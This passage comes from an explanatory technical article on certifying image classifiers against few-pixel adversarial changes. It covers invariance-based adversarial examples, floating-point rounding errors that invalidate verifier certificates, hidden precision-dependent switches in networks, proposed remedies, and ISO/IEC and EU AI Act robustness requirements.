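If the classifier misclassifies the original image, an attacked version can receive a certificate for the same wrong label. Users of a live system do not know the true labels, so they need to know how often certified labels are correct. Suppose that in the test of 1,000 scans, 10 misclassified images had certificates, in addition to the 620 correctly classified ones. Then 620 of 630 certified labels, or 98.4%, were correct. Certified accuracy counts only the 620, so a tester should report the other 10 separately.

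A few pixels can also change what a picture shows. Ruan and colleagues cite an experiment by Papernot and colleagues in which almost all of the 349 participants still recognised digits when fewer than 44 of the 784 pixels had changed. But Papernot and colleagues chose those changes to fool a network, and changes chosen to alter the digit itself can be much smaller. For example, adding a bar of 6 × 2 pixels can turn a 1 into a 7. If a classifier labels the original "1" and has a certificate for 12 pixels, it must also label the new 7 "1".

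In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues call such pictures invariance-based adversarial examples. They found that networks trained to resist changes within a given distance were more prone to these errors than ordinary networks. A certificate for a larger budget is therefore not always better. If a 1 and a 7 differ in 12 pixels, a classifier that labels both correctly can be robust to at most five changed pixels on both.

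Which label is correct also depends on the use. If a vandal paints a 30 sign to look like an 80, the legal limit is still 30, and a driver-assistance system should still output 30. A system that reads handwritten postcodes should output the digit the writer wrote, even if that digit differs from another by only a few pixels.

### Rounding errors

Most proofs treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers round almost every result. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this difference to find inputs that disproved a complete verifier's robustness claims for a trained network. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) showed similar attacks on certificates for linear models and on one neural network verifier.

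Gaussian smoothing has the same problem. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives a case in which the certified radius is 1.26 but an adversarial example lies at a distance of 0.8.

An attacker who supplies the network can do more damage. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0, while 64-bit arithmetic gives 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses this sum as a hidden switch in an MNIST network. The network's accuracy was 98.11% at one precision and 0.11% at the other, and all ten verifier configurations tested failed to detect the switch.

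Szász and colleagues also built switches that depend on the order in which a computer adds numbers. With one such switch, a network run in PyTorch on a graphics processor had an accuracy of 0.11% when it processed images singly and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten. All the verifiers detected that switch but missed a harder one, although none of the eight computing environments in the experiments activated the harder switch.

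The known errors are tiny for networks that have not been deliberately altered. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a certifier for L2 distance that Tobler and colleagues had proved correct for real arithmetic. On three ordinary networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less. A search at the usual radii found none for ordinary test images. Murray then added a million to every value in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled it in the output layer. Accuracy hardly changed, but at least 24 of 9,549 certificates at the usual radius became false. At least 7.9% of certificates were false for a CIFAR-10 network altered in the same way.

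Several of these researchers also propose remedies. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* suggests interval arithmetic that always rounds outwards, and Voráček and Hein give a sound version of smoothing that is about as fast as the original. Murray adds a bound on how far rounding can move the network's outputs, and certification still takes milliseconds. Szász and colleagues expect a sound verifier for deployed networks to need strong assumptions about the computer, such as that it adds numbers in a fixed order.

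Some of these demonstrations concern the kinds of tools that exact few-pixel verifiers use, though none of them uses few-pixel changes. CoVerD calls GPUPoly, which Murray counts among the few verifiers that account for rounding in the deployed network. When it accounted for rounding in 32-bit arithmetic, GPUPoly lost most of its certificates on most of Murray's networks. CoVerD and FocusBranch also fall back on optimisation solvers. An earlier attack by Zombori and colleagues, which exploits numerical errors in such solvers, caused three of the verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested to give wrong results.

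Certificates based on counting are less exposed. Ablation shows or hides each pixel exactly, without adding noise, and its proof uses the labels the network actually returns, as does the proof for submodels. The nearest-box classifier only compares pixel values and counts. All three still need the program to give the same answer every time for the same input. If the order of additions depends on the batch size, a submodel's vote could change even though none of its pixels has. A tester should therefore certify the program with the precision, batch size and processor it will have in use, and switch on deterministic execution where the software offers it.

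### Standards and law

ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. Users have to define the property they want to prove and the inputs it should cover. They can use the standard to guide a proof of robustness to changes in a few pixels, but it does not require one.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against adversarial examples and poisoned training data. The article does not specify a distance or pixel budget, or require a mathematical proof. A provider could present few-pixel certificates as evidence, along with attack results and tests of physical changes that the certificates do not cover.

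These duties do not apply yet. An amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026). Article 15 does not apply directly to a car's traffic-sign reader, because cars come under separate EU vehicle-approval rules.
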